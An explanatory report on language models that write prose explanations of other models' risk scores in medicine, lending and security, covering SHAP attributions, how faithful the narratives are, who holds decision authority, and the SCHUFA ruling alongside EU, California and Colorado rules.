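# Language models that explain other models' scores: who decides and who is responsible

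## How a language model comes to explain another model's score

Hospitals, banks and computer-security teams use statistical models to score cases. The score may be the probability that a patient will die, that a borrower will default or that an intruder is behind unusual network traffic. The model takes in data about one case and returns a number or a label, usually without a reason. Since about 2023, developers have been adding a second model, a large language model of the kind used in chatbots, which turns the number into a few sentences of prose and sometimes gives advice.

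Such a system is a stacked pipeline, because one model's output becomes another's input before a person sees it. The language model at the end is the explanation layer, and the text it writes about one case is the narrative. A doctor, loan officer or security analyst formally makes the decision but may read only the narrative, so the language model may in effect be deciding. It is also unclear whether responsibility for the result lies with the reader, the builders or the deployer (the hospital, bank or other organisation that put the system to use). Who decides and who is responsible both depend largely on what each stage passes to the next.

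### One patient, stage by stage

An invented patient, aged 74, is in an emergency department with a suspected infection. Her record shows a normal blood pressure and a blood lactate of 4.2 millimoles per litre, about twice the upper limit of normal. Lactate tends to build up when tissues run short of oxygen. A predictive model trained on the records of earlier patients gives her a score of 0.24, its estimate of her probability of dying in hospital. A real model would use dozens of inputs, but this example uses three.

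A second program calculates how much each input, or feature, moved the score. These amounts are called attributions, and the usual method for calculating them is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). Ordinary software then puts the score, the attributions and parts of the record into a prompt, the text that a language model responds to.

Designers make different choices about what to put in the prompt. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, gave their language models a description of the dataset, an explanation of SHAP values, the person's details alongside the averages for successful applicants, the predicted probability and the cut-off for a refusal. They included attributions for only the three most important features. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns*, describe a system that predicts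 whether a patient will return to the emergency department within 30 days. They add statistics for the whole patient population, so the language model can write that four visits in two months is well above the average of 1.03, which the attributions alone don't show.

The language model writes a narrative, which the clinician reads either on its own or alongside the score and a chart of the attributions. By then the record has been through a lot of processing. For instance, if only the top three attributions are passed on, the language model never receives the fourth, however close it was to the third.

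### What SHAP shows

SHAP divides up the gap between this patient's score and the model's average score:

score = base value + sum of the attributions

0.24 = 0.10 + 0.12 (lactate) + 0.05 (age) − 0.03 (normal blood pressure)

The base value is the model's average output over a reference group of patients. To calculate each attribution, SHAP averages a feature's contribution across all possible combinations of features, according to Van den Bulck and colleagues. It does this because a feature's contribution can depend on which others are already included. Suppose the model's output for the invented patient is 0.10 with no inputs filled in, 0.20 with only her lactate, 0.13 with only her age and 0.27 with both. Lactate then adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.14 if it comes after age, which averages to 0.12. Age adds 0.03 if it comes first and 0.07 if it comes after lactate, which averages to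 0.05. The two together raise the score by 0.04 more than the sum of their separate effects, and SHAP splits that extra equally between them. Blood pressure lowers the score by 0.03 in any order.

The sum holds only on the scale the software used to compute it. For many popular models that scale is log-odds, a transformed probability, and a narrative that reports log-odds as percentage points is wrong. Some methods that carry the SHAP name also don't add up in this way. In *Explainable artificial intelligence for postoperative analgesia risk stratification and clinical decision support*, Wang, Jian and Wu (2026) use what they call a "SHAP-inspired" method, which scrambles one feature, leaves the rest of the record alone, and measures how far the prediction moves. On average, this method would give the invented patient 0.14 for lactate, 0.07 for age and −0.03 for blood pressure. With the base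 value added, the total is 0.28, but the patient's score is 0.24.

Even exact attributions describe how the model calculated its score, not what caused the patient's condition. The 0.12 for lactate does not mean that bringing her lactate down would cut her risk of death by 12 percentage points, because lactate is largely a sign of whatever is going wrong. In 60% of the visits that Ahmed and colleagues studied, the entry for the patient's exercise habits was "Unclear/Other", and that category was among the strongest contributors to the model's score. An incomplete form does not cause a return to the emergency department, but the researchers suggest that the gaps may mark busy settings or clinicians who see sicker patients. A narrative that lists unclear exercise habits as a risk factor would therefore mislead readers about the patient, even though it describes the model accurately.

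### Restating, interpreting, recommending

Builders can give the explanation layer three quite different jobs. Here is the score of 0.24 written up for each.

| Job | Narrative | What it needs beyond the score and attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Restating | "The predicted risk of death in hospital is 24%, against an average of 10%. Lactate adds 12 percentage points and age adds 5. Normal blood pressure takes off 3." | Nothing |
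| Interpreting | "This patient's risk is more than twice the average. Her lactate suggests poor oxygen supply to the tissues, possibly from sepsis, and her normal blood pressure may be hiding early shock." | Medical knowledge |
| Recommending | "Start antibiotics and fluids now, repeat the lactate within two hours and ask intensive care to review her." | Medical knowledge, and a judgement about what is worth doing |

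The second narrative presents the patient's blood pressure as a warning, but the predictive model subtracted 0.03 from the score for it. The warning may well be medically sound, but a reader who takes it for a report of the score misunderstands what the model computed. In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) point out that narratives can contain assumptions that nobody can check against the SHAP values. A narrative's faithfulness is the extent to which it reports what drove the score. Researchers test it in ways described later in this report.

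A recommendation goes further, because a score contains no instruction. Somebody has to choose a cut-off and attach an action to it. In the experiments by Van den Bulck and colleagues, a predicted probability of 0.25 was enough to refuse an applicant credit, while 0.1 was enough to send a school pupil to remedial classes. A score of 0.24 would therefore have led to a loan for the applicant but remedial classes for the pupil. The researchers chose these cut-offs to get enough bad outcomes to analyse, which makes sense in an experiment but would make little sense in a bank's lending decisions.

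In practice, rephrasing and interpretation overlap. Ahmed and colleagues write that their layer only rephrases the SHAP output, but they also describe it as linking the patient's attributes to established medical knowledge, which is interpretation.

### Why builders add the layer

Language models are most commonly used to explain another model's score because attribution charts are hard to read. MIT's *Enabling AI to explain its predictions in plain language* (2024), a news article about a system named Explingo, says that a SHAP bar chart becomes unwieldy once a model has more than 100 features. *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) describes software meant to restate such explanations in prose. The software gives the language model a short list of features, each with its value and its contribution, and one line about what the score predicts. The language model turns "living area,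 2,090 square feet, 16,382.07" into a statement that the living space raises the predicted house price by about $16,400. Users write three to five sample narratives to set the style. A second language-model component grades each generated narrative, and a deployer can have the system show the chart instead when the grade is poor.

According to MIT, Zytek reasons that a language model that handles only the wording has fewer chances to introduce errors. The restriction is sensible, but it doesn't always hold. One of the sample narratives in Explingo, about a mushroom that is probably poisonous, ends with "Be careful!" The advice is reasonable, but it didn't come from any SHAP value.

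XAIstories, by contrast, is built for interpretation. Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 for a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences about why the scoring model could have made its prediction. The story for one refused loan applicant ends with a remark about the scoring model's emphasis on "financial stability and income sources". The attributions covered items such as account status, savings and employment, and GPT-4 added the theme that connects them.

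Readers understood these stories better than charts in some respects. Martens and colleagues asked 68 lay respondents to pick the sentence that best summarised a credit assessment. With a story, 83.8% chose correctly, compared with 33.8% with a SHAP plot. The advantage was smaller on a question about how changes in two features would affect the model's decision (64.7% against 48.5%), and it was not statistically significant on a third question. When respondents took the banker's role and made the credit decision themselves, 44.1% agreed with the model in either format. Comparing stories with SHAP plots among lay people is a weak test, because bank staff who read such plots every week might do much better. In a separate survey of data scientists, most found the stories convincing, but five objected that they rest on assumptions that may be false, which one described as "postulating beyond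 the facts".

The other reason for adding a layer is that a score alone leaves most of a clinician's questions unanswered. Imrie, Rauba and van der Schaar (2025), in *Redefining digital health interfaces with large language models*, list eleven such questions, from how the developers validated the score to what the guidelines recommend at a given level of risk. By their count, the usual interface answers only the question of what the patient's risk is. So they connected a language model to a heart-disease model made with AutoPrognosis, a tool that automates the building of medical risk models. For a woman with a score of 4.2%, the interface uses SHAP to report that age and family history did the most to raise her score, while her sex, not smoking and a low level of one blood fat lowered it. A companion system for QRisk3, a British calculator of heart-disease risk, also has access to the national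 clinical guidelines, so it can recommend an action.

Wang and colleagues built a system that predicts which patients will have poorly controlled pain after abdominal surgery, and a language model explains each prediction. For a 61-year-old woman whose pain score rose from 2 to 5 between the fourth and eighth hours, the predicted risk was 77.3%, and the rise in pain was the largest contributor. The language model receives the patient's details, the probability and the attributions, which show how much each factor contributed. The researchers explicitly instruct it not to produce new diagnoses, treatment recommendations or claims about causes, and they checked its explanations by hand against the numbers. The anaesthetist decides how to act on the prediction.

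It is less clear how much the prohibition achieves. One input to the predictive model is the choice between two painkillers, oxycodone and tilidine, and patients on tilidine did worse in the study's data. A narrative that lists tilidine among the reasons for a high score contains no recommendation, but an anaesthetist can easily infer that oxycodone might be the better choice. The prohibition is also easy to remove because it is only a few lines in a prompt. Wang and colleagues list "evidence-based recommendations" among the possible features of a future version.

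### Three places for the language model

In Explingo, XAIstories and the analgesia system, the language model runs after the predictive model and sends no data back to it. The builders decide once what the prompt will contain, and every case gets the same treatment. An auditor can compare the score, the attributions and the narrative for any patient.

In the AutoPrognosis interface, the clinician types questions to a chatbot, which calls the risk model as a tool. At each step the language model either runs a tool or works out in text what to do next, guided by short descriptions of the tools in its prompt. A "source" function lets the user check whether a figure came from a tool or from the language model. Imrie and colleagues found that such a system correctly answered 126 of 127 questions about heart-disease risk, while GPT-4 without tools correctly answered 56. They have not yet tested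 it with clinicians, which matters because what users see in a chat depends on what they ask. A doctor who asks for the risk and then for the recommended action may never look at an attribution.

Chat also makes it easy to ask what would happen if the patient's blood pressure were normal. In the QRisk3 version, the language model changes that entry and runs the calculator again. The result is the score of a different record, and the warning about causes applies to it in full, although Imrie and colleagues present it as a way to see what changing a risk factor might do for the patient.

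In the third arrangement, the language model arbitrates among several predictive models. Suppose a second model puts the invented patient's risk of deterioration at a reassuring 0.06, and the language model has to write one conclusion from that and the 0.24. Because the scores conflict, it can no longer just restate a score and has to give one of them more weight.

Several models can feed one report without a language model arbitrating between them. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, Khalid, Hussain and colleagues (2026) describe a heart monitor that runs one model to detect irregular heartbeats and another to estimate the probability that an attacker has tampered with the signal. A language model writes up the findings of both, but a fixed rule determines whether the reading is trusted. The system subtracts the probability of an attack from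 1 and adds a security warning to the report if the result is below a set threshold. Anyone can inspect that threshold and argue about it. An arbitrating language model weighs the findings afresh in every case, and rewording the prompt may be enough to change the result. The chat interfaces already involve a little of this case-by-case judgement, because the language model chooses which tool to run.

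## What it means for one part of a pipeline to decide

A loan officer who signs a refusal has the right to make that decision, but she may have little control over it if somebody else did the work behind it. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. In a company, for example, shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp whatever the company's divisions propose.

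### How an adviser gains control

Aghion and Tirole's model has two people. The principal has the right to decide, and the agent investigates the options and proposes one. With probability e, the agent finds out what every option is worth, and otherwise he learns nothing. The principal investigates too, and succeeds with probability E. If she is informed, she picks her own favourite. If only the agent is informed, she approves his proposal, because it is worth something to her on average and a blind choice could be disastrous. If neither is informed, they do nothing. Her expected payoff is:

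E × B + (1 − E) × e × αB − the cost of checking

B is the value of her favourite option, and α is the fraction of that value she can expect from the agent's favourite. The middle term covers the cases the agent controls, so he has real authority with probability (1 − E)e. If a clinician independently checks 20% of cases and her adviser always has an answer, the adviser decides (1 − 0.2) × 1 = 80% of cases.

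The clinician also chooses how much to check, and she checks less when the adviser's proposals suit her better. In the simplest version of the model, α is the chance that she and the adviser prefer the same option. If B is 1, checking reduces her payoff by E² and the adviser is always informed, she does best by checking a share (1 − α)/2 of her cases. When α is 0.6, she checks 20% of cases, and 32% of all decisions differ from what she would have chosen if she had checked. When α is 0.9, she checks only 5%. The adviser's real authority rises from 80% to 95%, but the share of decisions she would have made differently falls to 9.5%. An adviser can therefore gain real authority by making proposals that suit the clinician better, so a language model with a lot of real authority is not necessarily doing harm.

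The agent also gains control when the principal is overloaded or rushed. In the model, a principal with many subordinates investigates each one's proposals less, and a principal with little time is more likely to approve a proposal after a cursory look. Both conditions are normal in an emergency department.

### Where a language model breaks the assumptions

In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed agent admits that he doesn't know, because some options would be very bad for him. A language model has no such stake, and it writes a narrative for every case unless its builders arrange otherwise. The 80% figure assumes that an adviser who has an answer is informed. Suppose the adviser has good grounds in only 70% of cases. Aghion and Tirole's agent would then control 56% of decisions and admit that he doesn't know in another 24%. A language model that writes a narrative for every case would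 control the full 80%, including the 24% in which it has no good grounds.

The model also assumes that a principal who investigates successfully learns the whole truth. A clinician who opens the record after reading a narrative about lactate may look at the lactate, find it high and stop there. In a log of opened records, this would count as a check, but she looked at the lactate because the narrative was about it. Estimating E, the share of cases in which she forms her own view, from the log would therefore give too high a figure.

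One of Aghion and Tirole's arguments for looser supervision doesn't apply to language models. They argue that an agent works harder when he expects the principal to overrule him less often, so a company can gain from having overloaded managers. A language model doesn't put more effort into a case when the doctor is busy, so checking its advice takes the doctor's time but doesn't reduce the model's effort.

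The formula also treats the adviser as one person, while a stacked pipeline has a predictive model and an explanation layer. It can show that the clinician has handed over 80% of her decisions, but not which component received them. Calling the language model an explainer doesn't settle this either, because that role is a design choice and doesn't guarantee that the model won't influence the decision. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) reviewed 113 papers on decisions made with language models and identified 17 patterns in how people and models divide the work. It also tried these patterns on clinical diagnostic cases and found that the choice of pattern can change both the model's output and the decision.

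### The SCHUFA judgment

The EU's highest court has considered whether a company that only supplies a score can be the one that decides. SCHUFA is a private German company that sells lenders and other businesses scores for how likely people are to meet their payments. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and asked it to erase some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the EU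 court.

*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21, concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The judges of the Court of Justice of the European Union held that "decision" is a broad term, which can include calculating the probability that somebody will pay. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. On the effect of the score, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse consumers' loan applications "in almost all cases" when the score is insufficient. They concluded that producing a score is itself a decision if the score plays a "determining role" in the granting of credit.

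The judges supported this reading by pointing to the gap in legal protection that would otherwise arise. If scoring were only preparation and the bank alone decided, SCHUFA would escape the restrictions on automated decisions, although its score largely settled the outcome. The applicant would also lose her right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". She could not demand it from SCHUFA, which would not count as having made an automated decision, and the bank generally could not provide it because it doesn't know how the score works.

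Under the ruling, SCHUFA can still produce credit scores, but it needs one of the exceptions in Article 22 when lenders draw strongly on them. The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by national or EU law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. The judges left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German provision on scoring meets the second exception.

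Nathan Genicot welcomes the result in *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), but finds it awkward that whether a score is a decision depends on how the buyer uses it. OQ's score of 85.96% is a decision if a bank refuses everybody below 90%, but not if the bank treats it as one factor among many. SCHUFA has to give people certain information before it processes their data, when it can't yet know how every future buyer will use the score. Genicot suggests that the law could treat all credit agency scores as decisions, and cites an American statute that requires agencies to disclose scores whatever their later use. That rule would be easier to apply, but it would cover scores that had little influence on the outcome, and influence was the judges' reason for rejecting SCHUFA's defence.

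### Does the reasoning reach a narrative?

The judges did not consider generated text, so applying the ruling to a narrative requires an argument. Suppose a bank buys explanations from an outside vendor, and its loan officers refuse almost everyone whose narrative has a worried tone. Like SCHUFA, the vendor could say that the bank made the decision, and it could add that another company produced the score. The applicant would face a similar gap, because the bank might not know why the language model called her income "unstable". The Court of Justice looked at the effect of an automated output on what happened next, and text can have that effect as easily as a number. Having a person read the narrative does not fully answer this argument, because SCHUFA's scores also went to banks that made the formal decision, and the judges still applied the word "solely" to the production of the score.

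There are good arguments against treating a layer that explains a score as making a decision. The ruling concerns a "probability value" that one company calculates and passes to another, and the gap in protection arises because the two companies hold different information. A hospital or bank that runs its own pipeline holds the score, the attributions, the prompt and the narrative, so the person affected can direct her questions to it. A layer that only restates the score adds nothing, so any determining role belongs to the score. It would also be odd to count every summary that influences a reader as a decision, since clerks and junior doctors have long written summaries.

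The reasoning seems to apply best to an outside vendor whose text interprets the score or recommends an action and whose readers nearly always follow it, and least well to an in-house layer that only restates the score. In either case, a court would need evidence of what readers do after they receive the narrative, as the Wiesbaden court had for the score. A later judgment involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria concerns the explanation a person can demand, which is a separate matter.

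### Thresholds in other laws

The EU's AI Act of 2024 lists uses of AI that count as high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". To qualify, the system must do something limited, such as a narrow procedural task or preparatory work for an assessment. A builder could argue that an explanation layer that restates a model's score only prepares material for a human. However, the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and scoring a borrower is profiling. The argument therefore works only if regulators treat the layer as a separate system from the scoring model. In May 2026 EU bodies reached a political agreement to delay the Act's implementation, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark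 Colorado AI Act* (2026).

California's test depends on what the human does. Its rules on automated decision-making technology take effect on 1 January 2027 and apply to systems that "substantially replace" human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that this means using the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To be involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, must analyse it along with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. If a loan officer meets all three conditions, the rules don't cover the system, even if the narrative heavily influences her. The third condition is almost the definition of formal authority. The second is closer to real authority, but it only requires her to analyse the information, and she can do that carefully while still following the reasoning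 the narrative suggests.

Colorado instead regulates technology whose output "materially influences" a consequential decision, such as one about a loan or a job. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the output must be more than a trivial (de minimis) factor and must affect the outcome. The governor signed the law on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It repealed and replaced the state's 2024 AI Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The law firm ZwillGen notes that, unlike California, Colorado has no blanket exclusion for decisions that a human reviews. A company might still fall outside the law if its reviewers see the inputs as well as the output and use independent judgement.

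Under Colorado law, a tool is not automated decision-making technology if people use it only to summarize, organize, translate, draft or pass on material for human review in administrative processing. An explanation layer that only restates a score might qualify, but one that interprets the score or makes a recommendation would not. A related exclusion covers summaries only if "the system" produces no score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. If "the system" means the whole pipeline, this exclusion is hard to use because the pipeline always produces a score.

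The statute applies unevenly to the three fields in this report. It covers lending but not fraud prevention. Its definition of a consequential decision also excludes activities relating to cybersecurity technology. Most of its provisions don't apply to medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration oversees. Nor do they apply to hospitals and other health-care organisations covered by the federal privacy law HIPAA, except in employment decisions. If the invented patient's doctor worked in Denver, she would probably never have to apply the test.

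In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law proposed two ways to clarify "materially influence" in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). Under one, an output is excluded only if its impact was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". Under the other, it may be excluded if independent factors played a significantly larger role. Both options presume influence when an output such as a score or recommendation concerns the person in question, the decision-maker reviewed it before or while deciding, and the decision is consistent with it. The draft's list of outputs includes any "other inference", defined as an opinion, characterisation or non-objective conclusion. A narrative that calls an applicant's finances fragile would therefore seem to count as an output.

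Businesses dislike this approach. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* complains that the draft definitions are broader than those in California and the EU and could cover ordinary business activity. A revised draft of 6 October kept the presumption. Writing for the Chamber, Crenshaw (2026) asks in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for a narrower version that follows the statute. The rules were still a draft at the state's hearing on 26 October.

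### Why a high agreement rate proves nothing by itself

The Chamber has a point about evidence. Colorado's presumption relies partly on agreement between the output and the decision, and people can agree with a system that has not influenced them. Suppose that a doctor and a pipeline each give the right yes-or-no answer in 95% of cases, that their errors are unrelated, and that the doctor never sees the output. They are both right in 90.25% of cases and both wrong in 0.25%, so they agree in 90.5%. An auditor who saw only that figure might conclude that the doctor was simply approving the pipeline's output.

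A system can also have a lot of influence even when agreement with it is low. Suppose that in a set of difficult cases, doctors would choose the system's recommended option 20% of the time on their own, but 60% of the time after reading the recommendation. The agreement rate is only 60%, but the system has changed at least 40% of the decisions.

The finding that banks refuse nearly everybody with a low SCHUFA score has the same weakness on its own. Banks might refuse these applicants because they follow the score, or because their own review of each applicant's income and debts leads to the same answer. The stronger premise in that case was that lenders "draw strongly" on the score. The Wiesbaden court wrote this premise into its question, and the judges in Luxembourg accepted it.

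Counting how often people overrule the system doesn't establish who decides. Aghion and Tirole warn that an agent who expects the principal to refuse may not propose what he really wants, so a principal who rarely overrules him may still be powerful. Similarly, if the builders of a system rewrite its prompt each time doctors complain about a recommendation, the doctors will eventually have little to overrule because they have shaped the recommendations.

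Under the stricter option in Colorado's draft, a company can rebut the presumption by showing that the decision-maker recorded an independent judgement before seeing the output. This record is better evidence than an agreement rate because it shows what she would have done without the system. But if she changes her mind after seeing a score and a narrative together, the record can't show which one persuaded her.

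### The narrative swap test

To isolate the text, a researcher can change the narrative while holding the case and the score fixed, and see how many decisions change. This is the narrative swap test. For one case it compares two probabilities:

effect of the narrative = P(treat, given the case, score and text A) − P(treat, given the case, score and text B)

The researcher then averages the result over many cases. A reader who has seen one version of a case can't approach another version afresh, so the researcher randomly assigns different versions to different readers.

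Both texts should be plausible outputs of the explanation layer. For the invented patient with a score of 0.24, the urgent text might read, "Her risk of death is more than twice the average, and her lactate is well above normal." The reassuring text might read, "The model gives her a 76% chance of survival, and her blood pressure is normal." Both are accurate. Using a false text would test whether doctors notice errors, which is useful to know but doesn't show how much the explanation layer can vary its text while staying accurate.

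If the researcher also varies the score that readers see, the experiment shows how much the text influences them compared with the number. The figures in this table are all invented, and they show the percentage of patients whom doctors decide to treat.

| | Urgent text | Reassuring text | Effect of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 90% | 55% | 35 points |
| Low score | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
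| Effect of the score | 40 points | 45 points | |

The score has an average effect of (40 + 45) / 2 = 42.5 points, and the narrative an average effect of (35 + 40) / 2 = 37.5 points. Doctors treat a high-score patient with a reassuring narrative about as often as a low-score patient with an urgent one, so the narrative nearly cancels out the score when the two conflict.

The two averages add up to 80 points, the full difference between 90% and 10%, because the calculation averages each effect over both settings of the other factor, as SHAP does. Suppose that in daily use the language model always writes urgent texts for high scores and reassuring texts for low ones. An auditor comparing the two groups of patients would see treatment rates of 90% and 10% and might attribute all 80 points to the predictive model, even though almost half of the difference comes from the wording.

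An average of 37.5 points means that at least 37.5% of decisions depend on which text the doctor reads. The true share could be higher, because some doctors may distrust alarming language and treat less often after reading it, which would offset other doctors' changes in the average.

On this approach, an explanation layer decides to the extent that changing its text would change the outcome. Deciding is therefore a matter of degree, and the legal thresholds would differ. An effect of 37.5 points would be hard to call trivial in a Colorado lending case. It is much less certain to count as a "determining role" under the GDPR, because the score has a slightly larger effect and doctors still treat 10% of patients when both the score and the explanation point against treatment. In California, the size of the effect would not settle the question, because a reviewer can meet the three conditions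 and still be easy to persuade.

### Hard cases

The swap test measures how much the text influences the doctor, but not whether the language model determined the recommendation. Suppose a doctor always follows the narrative's recommendation, so swapping it changes every decision and the effect is 100 points. If the builders have instructed the language model to recommend treatment whenever the score is above 0.20 and never otherwise, and it always complies, then the predictive model and whoever picked 0.20 control the decision. The swap test therefore needs a companion measurement of how much the text varies between cases with the same score, or between repeated runs on one case. If a doctor instead approves treatment for everybody without reading, neither component influences the decision and the effect is zero, however high the agreement rate.

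A narrative can omit a caveat even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose the invented patient's lactate result is six hours old and she has had fluids since, but the narrative mentions only the high value. The researcher can compare that text with one that adds the age of the sample. If 90% of doctors treat her after reading the first and 70% after reading the second, the omission raises the treatment rate by 20 percentage points, which counts as influence just as the effect of an alarming adjective would. The test doesn't show who left the caveat out, though. If the prompt never included the time of the sample, the builders made the omission and the language model couldn't have corrected it. Researchers can also test only the omissions they think of, and a short narrative leaves out many of the facts in a record.

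The last case is a reader who would have agreed anyway. She treats the patient after either text, so the narrative did not decide, even though she read it and her decision matches it. Colorado's draft presumption could still apply to a loan officer in the same position unless she had recorded her view first or had other persuasive evidence of independent judgement. The definition is right about the decision to treat, but it can miss an effect on how carefully she worked. Suppose the urgent text agrees with her first impression, so she orders the usual antibiotic without opening the rest of the record, where she would have found an allergy. A test that records only whether she treats the patient would miss this influence. Researchers can detect it by also tracking which parts of the record each reader opens and exactly what she prescribes.

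## What the language model keeps, drops and adds

Researchers who test a narrative's faithfulness usually check only whether it matches the attributions in the prompt. A narrative can pass that test and still mislead readers about the patient or borrower if the attributions describe the predictive model incorrectly, or if what the model has learned is not true of the people it scores.

### Three links that can fail separately

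*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) defines faithfulness as agreement between the narrative and the explanation method, and assumes that the method is fully faithful to the model. That assumption isn't always true. For example, a narrative could exactly match the attributions from the "SHAP-inspired" method even though those attributions don't add up to the invented patient's score.

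The link from the model to the world can fail even when the other two hold. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) trained LightGBM, a common type of predictive model that combines many decision trees, on American loan records. In the trained model, a higher interest rate raised the predicted chance that the borrower would repay in full. Suppose a narrative about one applicant reads, "The 22% interest rate counted in favour of this loan." If that matches the attribution, it will pass a faithfulness check. But it would mislead a loan officer who took it as a fact about borrowers, since a higher rate makes a loan harder to repay. The model also receives the lender's risk grade and the monthly instalment, which overlap with the interest rate, and the odd attribution probably comes from how the model split their shared effect among the three.

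The score can be out of date. If the hospital has improved its care for infections since it collected the training data, perhaps only 15% of patients like the invented patient now die. A narrative that accurately reports her score of 24% would then overstate her risk of dying.

### Copying a ranking and guessing one

A language model can report attributions reliably only if it receives them. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, compared two roles for the model, "translator" and "autonomous explainer". The translator receives a list of features ranked by how much they contributed to the score. The autonomous explainer receives only the borrower's details and the predicted probability of default, and has to work out which features mattered.

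The researchers used 39,239 loans from the online lender LendingClub, each with 24 features. They trained a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, and an XGBoost model, which combines decision trees. They ranked the features by coefficient times value for the logistic regression and by SHAP for XGBoost. GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash then each processed 500 loans per predictive model, split equally between correct and incorrect predictions.

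As translators, the language models made one mistake in 3,000 rankings. Claude changed "delinquencies in the past two years" to "delinquencies in the past two months". But the models were following a prompt to copy the feature names in the order shown and write no prose, so the result shows that they can copy a list, which is much easier than writing a narrative from it.

As autonomous explainers, the language models had to name the four most important features. The table shows the average share of those four that matched the predictive model's own top four, with and without two worked examples in the prompt.

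| Language model | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 20% | 52% | 21% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 42% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 18% | 10% | 20% |

Picking four of the 24 features at random would get about 17% right on average. Without examples, Claude and Gemini did worse on the logistic regression, which suggests that they applied a consistent idea of what matters in lending that didn't match the predictive model. Examples helped, but even GPT-4-turbo named all four correctly for only 13 of the 500 loans with logistic regression and 3 of the 500 with XGBoost. Geng and colleagues suggest that XGBoost is harder to imitate because its attributions vary more from one borrower to the next. Newer language models may guess better, but they would still be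 guessing, because the ranking isn't in the prompt.

A reader can't easily tell a guess from a report. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, similarly points out that a language model can predict a person's choice and give a persuasive reason for it without having found the real one. Wang asks researchers to check whether a weaker system, such as a narrator that knows only the outcome, would pass the same evaluation. The autonomous explainer is close to that weaker system. If readers rated its narratives as highly as a translator's, their ratings would not be evidence of faithfulness.

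A language model's account of its own scores can be wrong too. AlMarri and colleagues had three small open models estimate each borrower's chance of repaying from 21 features, without training on the loan data. They measured how often each model ranked a repaid loan above a defaulted one, where 0.5 is chance. LightGBM, a conventional machine-learning model, scored 0.73, compared with 0.67 for Gemma 2, 0.65 for Llama 3.1 and 0.61 for Qwen 2.5. The researchers also asked the language models whether each feature helps or hurts, and compared the answers for two features with SHAP values calculated on 250 loans. All three models answered that a high ratio of debt to income hurts, but high ratios raised Gemma's predicted chance of repayment. The answers about the other feature, the lender's risk sub-grade, agreed with the SHAP values. A comparison of only two features is weak evidence about how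 well language models explain their own scores in general.

The comparison with LightGBM is more useful for stacked pipelines. Loan length was LightGBM's third most important feature, but it had almost no effect on Gemma or Qwen. A higher interest rate lowered the predicted chance of repayment in all three language models but raised it in LightGBM. A language model explaining LightGBM's score would therefore sometimes have to contradict what it has learned about loans.

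### Checking and rewriting the narrative

Builders can catch some errors by comparing each narrative with its attributions. Explingo's grader lets a deployer reject a poor narrative, while He and Martens have the language model repair it:

1. A narrator, which is a language model with the SHAP table in its prompt, writes up to ten sentences about the four most important features.
2. An evaluator, also a language model, extracts three things from the text for each feature: its rank, whether it raised or lowered the prediction, and its value.
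3. Ordinary code compares these with the SHAP table and lists the mismatches.
4. In some versions, a critic turns the list into instructions, such as changing a positive influence to a negative one.
5. The narrator rewrites the text, and the cycle repeats until the check finds no errors or the system reaches its limit on rounds.

The researchers tested this on 100 cases from five datasets, covering exam results, football awards, credit, diabetes and stroke. They chose the worst of four batches of narratives as the starting point. The best version used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both narrator and evaluator, without a critic. It reduced the number of narratives with errors from 30 to 6 after one rewrite and to 3 after the second. Accuracy on rank rose from 90.5% to 99%, and accuracy on direction from 95.8% to 100%. When five language models voted on what each narrative claimed, only one faulty narrative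 remained. Other narrators needed more explicit help. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, left 14 faulty narratives without a critic and 5 with one.

Adding an agent to improve the flow of the text undid most of these gains. With Claude, 28 narratives still had errors after two rewrites, and accuracy on rank fell to 86%, below its starting level. The agent suggested grouping similar features, which changed their order, and sometimes reversing a feature's influence to fit common sense. This is awkward for builders, who add an explanation layer largely because prose is easier to read than a chart.

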